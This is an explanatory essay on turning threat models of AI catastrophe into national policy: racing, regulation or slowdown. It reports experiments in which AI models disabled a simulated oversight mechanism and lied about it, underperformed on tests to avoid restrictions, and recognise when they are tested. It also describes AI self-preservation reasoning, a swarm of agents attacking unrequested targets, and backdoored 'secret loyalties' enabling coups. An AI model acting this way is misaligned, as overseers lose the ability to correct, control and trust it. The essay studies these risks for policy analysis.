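# From a threat model of AI catastrophe to a policy: when to regulate at home, slow down or race ahead

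## The decision a government faces

Many researchers, company heads and officials believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe, but they disagree about what a government should do if they are right. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing disasters can catch up. A day later, ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported, US President Donald Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins".

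This may be partly because Amodei is worried and Trump is not, since Trump also said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". But someone who accepts the danger can still want to race if they fear something else more. Amodei's essay is mostly about AI systems that escape human control and people who use AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, and both dangers grow if capabilities advance faster than safeguards. Trump's answer reflects a fear that China will take the lead in AI, which Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, called a national security threat. Many people hold both fears, including Amodei, who writes that holding back may simply place AI in the hands of authoritarian powers and that building it too fast is reckless. His company, Anthropic, argues in a pair of scenarios for 2028 that democracies have to lead in AI.

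A government that believes AI is dangerous still has to choose a policy, and the choice depends mostly on its threat model, a description of who or what would cause a harm, by which steps, and what would prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) separates three dangers in a contest between the United States and China: a rival may pull ahead, the contest may set off a war, and people may lose control of the AI itself. Speed is arguably a remedy for falling behind. It is more likely to cause a war than to prevent one, since a government that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage may prefer to strike first. Which country runs the data centre makes little difference to the danger of losing control.

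### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the label moves to newer models as they appear. Training and running one takes computing power, or compute, which in practice comes from very large numbers of specialised chips. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. Chips are physical goods whose sale a government can block, which is one reason export controls come up so often in arguments about rivals.

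Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence in nearly the same way and adds that no definition is universally accepted. A US executive order has since made the word more confusing by renaming AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). That usage would include even simple AI such as a spam filter. The older, narrower meaning is the one that matters for catastrophe.

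Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, might carry AI from the human level to far beyond it. Each better system is also a better researcher, so the next round goes faster. Rendall and colleagues note that the loop could work by improving software, chip quality or chip manufacturing capacity. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change an economy. Amodei thinks the loop began operating across the industry in about the summer of 2026, and gives this as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

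Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult partly because developers train a system by rewarding what it does, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour later. If alignment fails in a capable enough system, the result may be loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. A perfectly obedient system makes misuse easier.

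The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as damage to labour markets. It has no separate category for one state dominating another, although most arguments for racing start from that danger.

### Five policies

*Racing* means speeding up development to reach a capability before a rival, at some expense to safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject racing but fairly describe it as the view that powerful nations serve their own interest by accelerating until they have AGI, before their competitors do. A more careful version includes a safety argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should build up a lead (the time a rival would need to reach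 the frontrunner's present capability) and then spend part of that time on alignment once recursive self-improvement is under way. Rendall and colleagues doubt, among other things, that the present US government cares enough about alignment to use the lead that way.

*Domestic regulation* here means binding rules that one country sets for AI developers in its jurisdiction while development continues at close to full speed. Amodei's first proposal would count as domestic regulation if a government made it law. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as supervisors sometimes do in banks, to report incidents and check whether the company keeps its commitments. The White House agreement of 29 September 2026 is closer to racing than to domestic regulation, because its commitments are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety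 Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

A *slowdown* is a deliberately lower rate of capability progress, and a pause is a temporary slowdown to zero. A country can slow down *alone*, holding back its own developers whatever its rivals do. David Sacks, a White House adviser, told Amodei and his peers that they didn't need the government for this because they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Amodei points out that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. An agreement among American companies also wouldn't bind Chinese ones.

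Rivals can also slow down *by agreement*. Amodei would begin with common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, then try for whatever is possible with authoritarian governments. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and proposes a halt that the parties would enforce worldwide and that each could verify.

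Under *acceleration to demonstrate danger*, a government or company pushes ahead so that AI does something alarming while people can still stop it, in the hope that the alarm will lead to rules or a treaty that argument alone could not achieve. They are hoping for a warning shot, meaning a visible AI failure or harm, short of catastrophe, that could change what people believe about the danger. There is some reason to think this could work. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and Amodei's other reason for wanting a slowdown was an actual incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. From the outside, this policy would look very much like racing, though its aim is to convince people rather than to arrive first.

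Real proposals mix these options. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race ahead and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength, and Amodei's plan has elements of both regulation and agreement. Still, at any given moment, a government has to decide whether to change how fast its country's developers are moving.

### Expected value, and losses that nobody can undo

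The usual way to compare options with uncertain results is by their expected value. For each option, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products.

Take a government that can go at full speed or slow down. Let a safe arrival in first place be worth 100, and call the size of a catastrophic loss C. At full speed there is a 15% chance of catastrophe and an 85% chance of collecting the 100. Slowing down cuts the chance of catastrophe to 5%, but the benefits come later and a rival may get there first, so a safe outcome is worth only 70 on average. Then:

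- Full speed: 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × C = 85 − 0.15C
- Slowing down: 0.95 × 70 − 0.05 × C = 66.5 − 0.05C

If the catastrophe is as bad as first place is good (C = 100), full speed scores higher than slowing down, by 70 to 61.5. Slowing down scores higher if the catastrophe is five times as bad (C = 500), by 41.5 to 10. The two options score the same at C = 185. Two officials who agree on every probability can therefore still choose different policies because they disagree about how bad the worst case is.

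They can also agree about the worst case but disagree about what the rival will do. Suppose the rival carries on, so carelessly that the chance of catastrophe stays at 15% whatever this government does. Slowing down is then worth 59.5 − 0.15C, which is less than the 85 − 0.15C from not slowing down, however large C is. An enormous C favors slowing down only to the extent that slowing down makes the catastrophe less likely, which advocates of caution sometimes overlook.

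All these numbers are invented except the 15%, which Roussel and colleagues use in a model of two states that each choose between racing and pausing. They chose it by judgement after looking at surveys. The median forecast for human extinction in these surveys is often around 5%, but between 38% and 51.4% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on that scale.

C also differs from the losses caused by ordinary policy mistakes. When a tax or a building code turns out badly, a later government repeals it, and the country that made the mistake bears most of the harm. Roussel and colleagues name two features that set the loss of control over superintelligence apart, its global scale and its irreversibility. Irreversibility rules out trial and error, which is how most policy improves. It also rules out averaging, because the government is making one bet rather than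 thousands of small ones that it could expect to come out near their expected value overall.

The global scale of a catastrophe distorts how each country weighs the risks and benefits of racing. A country that races keeps much of the benefit if it wins and bears only part of the harm if it fails, so a national calculation leaves out most of the damage. A country that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, coming second can at worst wipe out the value of winning, while a catastrophe can do more harm than winning is worth.

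Slowing down could also lead to irreversible harm. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could keep a totalitarian regime in power more or less permanently, and a government that believes this has another permanent loss to weigh. Delay also harms people who need medical advances sooner. Amodei, who wants the slowdown, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

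Better estimates of the probabilities would help, but they may not come in time. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Some people would rather skip the calculation and set a limit on the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. Many people would agree, but a limit helps a government choose only if at least one available policy keeps the risk below it.

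### How the debate developed

Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, and the first models of AI races resemble them. In the best known, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, the team with the highest score wins, and its level of safety determines the odds of avoiding disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to cut theirs. *To regulate or not* (2019) added the assumption that safe development both costs more and takes longer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a new model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a low risk of disaster keeps two firms racing perpetually and a high risk rules out racing. The argument about racing reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute,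 a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models and collected over 30,000 signatures. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The case for racing also gained official support. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public backed it. Amodei's essay followed, and within days Chinese state media had called the proposal an American containment strategy and European governments had said that halting AI was not an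 option, according to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026).

### The questions to answer

A government choosing among the five policies, or checking someone else's choice, needs answers to eight questions. The order matters because most of the answers depend on earlier ones.

1. How would the catastrophe happen, how likely is it, and which of its steps depend on the speed of development?
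2. What does a country actually gain by coming first? If the advantage is small, or spies can copy it within months, much of the case for racing goes.
3. What will the rival do if this country races, and what will it do if this country holds back?
4. How much time does a slowdown buy, and what would people do with it? Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to learn much from.
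5. Would a demonstration of the danger convince the people who need convincing, and would it do so before the danger got out of hand?
6. Which steps towards the catastrophe can rules at home block, and which can happen abroad regardless?
7. Which other countries have to take part, and how could each of them tell whether the others were complying?
8. Which policy does each plausible set of beliefs support, and which belief would have to change before the choice did?

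## State how the catastrophe would happen

A threat model helps a government choose a policy only if it includes steps that a policy could interrupt, which a general claim like "superintelligence is dangerous" does not. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires three things: AI systems become capable of undermining human control, they have a propensity to do so, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity. The chance of catastrophe is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both. With invented values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, it is 12%. If a year of alignment research halves the second probability, it falls to 6%. Reaching superintelligence before a rival changes none of the three probabilities, unless the rival would have been more careless.

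A chain of steps can still leave out what a policymaker needs to know. Six questions matter most:

1. *Whose AI causes the harm?* A government can give orders to its own companies and usually can't give them to anyone else's.
2. *Does the harm cross borders?* If so, a country that behaves well can still suffer it.
3. *Does it depend on who is first?* Racing is a remedy only if it does.
4. *Does time reduce it?* Time does nothing by itself, so the threat model has to say who would use it and for what.
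5. *Do signs come early enough to act on?* If they do, a government can afford to wait for them.
6. *Can one country prevent it?* If not, rules at home are at best part of the answer.

People tend to be too optimistic about how much warning there would be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of September 1973. Six months before the coup, President Salvador Allende's coalition won 44% of the vote, up from 36% in 1970, so anyone watching the elections would have seen a government getting stronger. A capable AI system that schemed in secret and moved fast might give as little warning.

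Most arguments about AI catastrophe rest on one or more of six threat models. A seventh view is that there is no catastrophe to prevent.

### Loss of control

Training can give an AI system the wrong goal in at least two ways. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for the goal they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

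These mistakes are harmless in a game but could be catastrophic in a system that can plan over long periods, hide what it is doing and survive attempts to shut it down. The danger is greater if people have connected the system to cloud computing or other infrastructure. Bengio explains in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* why such a system might turn on people. An AI that aims to preserve itself would resist being switched off, and this aim could arise as a side effect of an innocuous goal. He adds that bargains tend to hold when neither side can be confident of defeating the other, but a superintelligence might be confident of defeating people.

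*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls loss of control the default outcome if superintelligence comes soon. Other experts consider loss of control implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or because they think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Laboratory experiments support some of these steps. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, because the systems failed at long tasks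 and could not reliably copy themselves to new machines. But their evidence stops before December 2025, and progress has sped up since then. Amodei thinks a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked outside computer systems this year could have done catastrophic damage if it had been more capable. The sceptics' hope for monitoring has also weakened, since models now regularly recognise when they are being tested.

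If the catastrophe happens this way, extra time is valuable, provided that developers spend it on alignment. This is a reason for a slowdown that covers everyone near the frontier. Bengio points out that perfect coordination would remove the need to solve alignment first, since every country could refrain from building an AI that might escape control. A country that slows down alone gains time only while nobody else is close to building such an AI.

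### Misuse for biological or cyber attack

A person or group that wants to cause mass harm gets access to a capable model and bypasses its safeguards. The model supplies expertise that they lack. They obtain equipment and materials, make a pathogen and release it before anyone stops them. A cyberattack has fewer steps because the attacker doesn't have to grow a pathogen.

There is strong evidence that models have the expertise. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That year, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. It is harder to know how much this help matters in a real laboratory. Researchers study this with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model, usually on harmless tasks that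 resemble the dangerous ones. Early studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one found a substantial effect. Some experts reply that novices would still struggle to get regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Safeguards are also rare outside the big companies. Only 3% of the 375 specialised biological AI tools in one survey had any.

Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to find and patch flaws first. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), argues that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. The MIRI team agrees and is pessimistic about plans that rely on building defences faster than weapons.

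Who wins the AI race hardly matters to the threat from terrorists, because a terrorist only needs a model that is good enough, and more people can get one as models spread. Domestic regulation is the natural response. Amodei wants independent testers to check every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants the government to have the power to block a model that fails. Such rules have a limited effect, though, because terrorists can instead use foreign models that anyone can download.

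### Domination by a hostile state

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs this account from the writings of its supporters, including Aschenbrenner and Amodei. A country automates its AI research, and its AI systems then improve so quickly that even a small lead keeps growing. The country uses these systems to develop weapons and defences that its opponents cannot match, perhaps including missile defences that could stop a nuclear retaliation. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological superiority to dominate all rivals, and it forces every other AI programme to stop.

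Amodei says that if powerful AI amounts to a country of 100 million geniuses, its owner can put 10 million on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, and so on. He thinks a nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

The evidence gets weaker with each step. AI already speeds up AI research, but the unassailable lead and the defeat of nuclear deterrence are extrapolations. The account also holds only if the winner can control the AI it has built.

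Of the threat models on the list, this one depends most on who is first, so it is the one that favours racing. A slowdown by one country makes the danger worse, because its rival uses the time too. But a country can also protect its lead by holding its rival back. Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries, which would lengthen the democracies' lead without speeding up their own developers.

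### Seizure of power at home

A coup normally needs many people, and any of them may refuse to take part or may reveal the plan. Advanced AI could do their jobs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the company's next model before anyone outside has seen it. Without oversight, they begin using it to gather power for themselves.

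Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) made the fullest case that this could happen in *AI-enabled coups*. The summary by Forethought, their organisation, lists three things that would make a coup easier: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access for a few people to capabilities such as superhuman planning or cyber offence. It says the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that even established democracies are at risk. An automated army would be the most direct route. Amodei notes that trained soldiers may object to an unlawful order, while a drone army might obey it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that foreign enemies, people at the companies that build the army or politicians already in office could take control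 of it, for instance through a backdoor or instructions planted by an insider.

So far, this account rests mostly on reasoning about what future systems would make possible. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, which shows that a secret loyalty is possible in principle. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody has established whether such tampering would work in practice, and some researchers expect ordinary security to prevent it.

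The harm starts at home and a single country can do a lot to prevent it, so this account also supports domestic regulation, though of a different kind from the rules that stop terrorists. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several stakeholders, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. But the head of the government writing the rules may be one of the people they need to guard against. Amodei concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of the technology, and suggests that a court or legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. Racing makes all this harder, since it tends to leave the best systems secret and controlled by a few people.

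### War set off by the race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the racers' own belief that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If this is true and both sides know it, a nuclear power that sees its rival about to succeed expects to lose its deterrent. It might decide to attack data centres and chip factories while it still can, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones. If it does, the victim retaliates and the war escalates.

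Katzke and Futerman argue that a government might attack a nuclear-armed rival even if doing so seems about as dangerous as letting it win, because it might expect to keep a limited strike limited and prefer that gamble to certain defeat. They think a country can race without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or believe they can still win. The first contradicts the racers' own assumptions. The second is unlikely because the project needs enormous data centres. The third means the race is close, so the country that hoped to secure its position by racing may well lose.

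This argument comes from deterrence theory and is supported by research on earlier arms races, but no direct evidence shows how a government would behave if superintelligence seemed close. The argument is weaker if AI improves armies gradually, because other countries can then keep up and have less reason to strike. The war account is therefore most convincing to people who also find the domination account convincing, though the two favour opposite policies. Katzke and Futerman recommend an agreement not to build superintelligence, with ways for each side to check on the other. Extra time helps only if governments use it to negotiate such an agreement.

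### Gradual disempowerment

AI systems might never attack anyone, and people could still lose control of their future. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need them. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, then:

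1. Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't, and money stops flowing mainly to workers.
2. Governments raise their taxes from AI profits instead of wages, which gives them less reason to listen to citizens.
3. AI surveillance and automated security forces make protest ineffective.
4. Companies use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which removes obstacles to further automation.
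5. People can no longer command resources or change decisions, and eventually may not be able to secure what they need to live.

This catastrophe can happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks, so solving alignment would not prevent it. People might not object for a long time, because the early stages could look like prosperity, with a growing economy, less crime and better public services.

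States that live on oil or other rents tend to be less responsive to their citizens, which gives the argument some support. The labour statistics that Bengio and colleagues reviewed show little sign of the first step. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment, though others found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption seems a real weakness, because voters who are losing their incomes still have votes for some time and may well interrupt that progress.

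Policy here has to govern how people use AI as well as how fast developers improve it, because existing models could keep replacing workers during a pause. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenues. They see these measures mostly as stopgaps. A country that adopts them alone gives up wealth, and the most powerful economies might end up being those where citizens have the least power. This is a reason to regulate at home first and reach an international agreement soon after. Racing adds to the problem, because competition between states is one of the pressures to hand decisions to AI.

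### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, named this view in 2025. It overlaps with what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, a broad set of views that AI will take over some or most human tasks but will not make one country all-powerful or drive humanity extinct. The harms they associate with the doctrine are unemployment, concentrated wealth, deceptive media and decisions nobody is responsible for. The doctrine's supporters range from very optimistic to gloomy.

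The best evidence for the view that AI is a normal technology is its uneven spread through the economy. Bengio and colleagues cite a US estimate that reported use ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Many supporters also expected AI itself to improve slowly, and that expectation has held up poorly. Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) mentions, as one possible reason for the public alarm of September 2026, that AI had just solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics. The case for normality now depends mostly on slow adoption.

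If the view is right, a government should regulate AI sector by sector, as it does other products, and let development continue at full speed. Slowing down would delay the benefits without preventing a catastrophe. Racing ahead would waste money and sacrifice caution for an ordinary commercial advantage.

### The accounts side by side

| Account | Whose AI? | Crosses borders? | Depends on who is first? | Does time reduce it? | Early signs? | Can one country prevent it? | Policy it favours |
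|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Any frontier developer's | Yes | Only if the leader is more careful | Yes, if spent on alignment | Some, but models can recognise tests | No | Slowdown by agreement |
| Misuse | Any that attackers can get | Yes | Hardly | Yes, if spent on defences | Better for cyber than for biology | Partly | Domestic regulation of models |
| Domination by a hostile state | The rival's | Yes | Yes | No, if the rival uses it too | Some, from the rival's progress | Perhaps, by staying ahead | Racing |
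| Seizure of power at home | The country's own | Mostly no | No | Yes, if spent on checks and audits | Few | Largely | Domestic regulation of those in charge |
| War set off by the race | That of whoever seems about to win | Yes | Yes, in the eyes of the attacker | Only if spent on negotiation | Yes, from threats and build-up | Partly, by not racing | Slowdown by agreement |
| Gradual disempowerment | Everyone's | Yes, through competition | No | Yes, if institutions adapt | Yes, but they look like prosperity | No | Domestic regulation of use, then agreement |
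| Normal technology | Everyone's | Little | Little | Little | Yes | Mostly | Ordinary regulation at full speed |

Many of these entries are debatable, and changing one may change the last column. Two of the five policies don't appear in that column. Slowing down unilaterally also requires believing that no rival is close behind or that rivals will follow. Accelerating to demonstrate danger requires believing that people will respond to a warning shot in time.

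### What the probability estimates can support

The best-known figures come from a survey published in 2024, in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Smith reports a median answer of 5% to 10%, depending on the wording, and an average between 15% and 20%. The average is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

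One version of the question asked about future AI advances in general, and another asked only about people's inability to control future AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was higher, at 10% compared with 5%. Answers that change this much with the wording are rough impressions, and policy shouldn't depend on the difference between 5% and 10%.

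Newer statements come from individuals and differ in what they estimate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". His estimate has a deadline and covers a narrower outcome than the survey's, which included disempowerment. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting his colleagues' views and gave no probability. Bengio and colleagues, who had over 100 experts to draw on, gave no figure for loss of control. They said opinion varied greatly and detailed threat models were still lacking.

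These numbers show that fear of catastrophe is common among people who know the technology well, so a government can't justify treating the chance as zero by saying that serious people don't worry about it. But nobody can check the estimates against past extinctions, and expertise in machine learning doesn't make someone a good judge of what China or a terrorist group will do.

These forecasts are also hard to use in an expected-value calculation because each already includes a guess about policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A forecast of 10% might come from someone who expects an 18% risk under racing and 2% under a slowdown, and thinks each equally likely. It might also come from someone who expects 10%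 whatever anyone does. Only the first person has a reason to slow down, and it is a strong one. Policymakers need a separate estimate for each policy, which the surveys don't provide.

### Averaging opposite dangers

These accounts require different policies, so no one policy suits them all. The most common mistake is to add them together into a single "risk from AI" and then ask which policy suits a risk of that size.

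Imagine two ministers who both put the risk at 20%. The first is mostly afraid of losing control (15%) and a little afraid of foreign domination (5%). The second has the same fears the other way round. They agree that racing would raise the risk of losing control by 40% and cut the risk of domination by 60%. They also agree that slowing down alone would cut the risk of losing control by 40% and raise the risk of domination by 60%. If both outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen, the totals are:

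- First minister: 21 + 2 = 23% under racing, and 9 + 8 = 17% under a slowdown.
- Second minister: 7 + 6 = 13% under racing, and 3 + 24 = 27% under a slowdown.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern isn't unusual. The ministers agree about the total risk and about what each policy would do to each threat, but they should still vote on opposite sides. It is fine to add up the risks after estimating a policy's effect on each threat separately.

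The MIRI team's comparison of four strategies is a good example of assessing threats separately. It rates a US national project to build advanced AI as high-risk for loss of control, war and "bad lock-in", but low-risk for misuse, because a single guarded project keeps dangerous models away from terrorists. It rates an internationally coordinated halt as low-risk for everything except lock-in, which is medium. The team favours a halt, and others would rate the strategies differently. The lock-in category is also too broad. It covers any harmful and lasting political order, including both conquest by a foreign dictatorship and a coup at home, but a secretive national project might protect a country from conquest while making a coup easier.

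Loss of control and foreign domination are easy to confuse because they begin in the same way. Amadori and colleagues observe that people who fear one largely agree with people who fear the other about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. The two groups disagree about whether the builders of a superintelligence can keep it under control. Someone who comes to believe that the builders can't should switch from racing to trying to stop the race, even if their estimate of the total risk doesn't change.

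## Test whether coming first is worth it

Someone who fears a hostile state more than a runaway AI has a reason to race, but only if four things are true:

1. The first country to own advanced enough AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A rival is trying to get there first.
3. The rival's victory would be very bad.
4. Speeding up makes that victory less likely.

Aschenbrenner made this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which reportedly influenced US policy circles. Amodei holds a milder version. In September 2026 he wrote that Americans and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China pulled ahead in AI, and that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard quotes this passage and replies that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it.

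The two positions lead to different policies. Amodei's fear is a reason not to fall behind, but a country can keep up without going as fast as it can. The case for racing at full speed also depends on the last premise, which gets much less attention than the others.

### Would the first owner dominate?

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War. In 1991 a US-led coalition destroyed an Iraqi army at least as large as itself in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost over 3,000. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of two or three years would give about the same advantage.

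Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome those too. Better sensors would find submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for every missile. This is speculation about machines nobody has built, and they would have to work almost perfectly. An attack that destroyed 99% of a 500-warhead arsenal would leave five warheads, which is probably enough to deter most governments.

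Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first is enough. If AI capability were measured in levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If progress is continuous, no single invention wins the race, and the leader has to get far ahead and stay there.

They give several reasons why that would be hard. Catching up may be cheaper than pushing the frontier forward, partly because a follower can train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. A follower can also steal the better model. On a common five-level scale of computer security, people generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and stopping a determined, well-resourced state takes level 5. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, and the robotics that would help build them was progressing fairly slowly when they wrote in 2025. A rival that sees itself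 losing may also resort to sabotage.

The best reply is that a short lead may be enough if AI improves itself. Suppose two countries' AI capabilities both double every six months and one country is six months behind. The follower has half the leader's capability. If recursive self-improvement then cuts the leader's doubling time to one month, the leader will double six times in the next six months and become 64 times as capable as it was, while the follower will have just reached the leader's old level. The lead is still six months, but the gap in capability has grown from 2-fold to 64-fold. Aschenbrenner had something like this in mind when he wrote that "mere months" could be decisive, since they could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

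This reply is serious, especially if Amodei is right that self-improvement began across the industry this summer. But the follower may reach the same fast phase six months later, so the leader has to turn its better models into military power within that time. Building factories and armies takes longer than copying software. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces without new factories, which would solve this problem if it worked against a nuclear arsenal.

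Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's second answer is that a country has a decisive advantage only while it controls its AI, and control is most likely to fail during very rapid self-improvement. They conclude that supporters of racing should lower their estimate of its expected benefit "modestly". That seems about right, because their arguments make domination less likely but don't rule it out.

### Could the winner control what it had won?

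Katzke and Futerman develop this thought into an argument about consistency. They don't dispute the racers' premises. They ask what else would have to be true:

1. To give its first owner a decisive military advantage, an AI would have to defeat nuclear deterrence and outmatch every other frontier AI.
2. Gradual progress probably wouldn't achieve this, because rivals would keep pace or intervene. Capability would have to jump.
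3. An AI that can defeat a superpower can also destroy the country that built it, if that country loses control.
4. A jump leaves little time to develop methods of control, and the methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones. Racing also draws effort from control research to capabilities.

So a person who thinks the prize is enormous should also think that losing control would be a disaster, and should worry more than usual that it will happen. This argument works against anyone who describes superintelligence as an invincible weapon when talking about China and as an ordinary product when talking about safety. Bauschard unfairly accuses Amodei of a similar inconsistency. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would run alignment risks, and that China could dominate democracies militarily even if it avoided those risks.

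The argument is much stronger on how bad a loss of control would be than on how likely it is. Power alone doesn't make a system disobedient. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood and argue only that it is higher if AI confers a decisive advantage. Even if the risk rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, many governments would accept it to avoid conquest. The step from rapid progress to failed control is plausible but depends on how hard alignment is. If AI systems can do alignment research as fast as they do capabilities research, a jump in capabilities is less dangerous.

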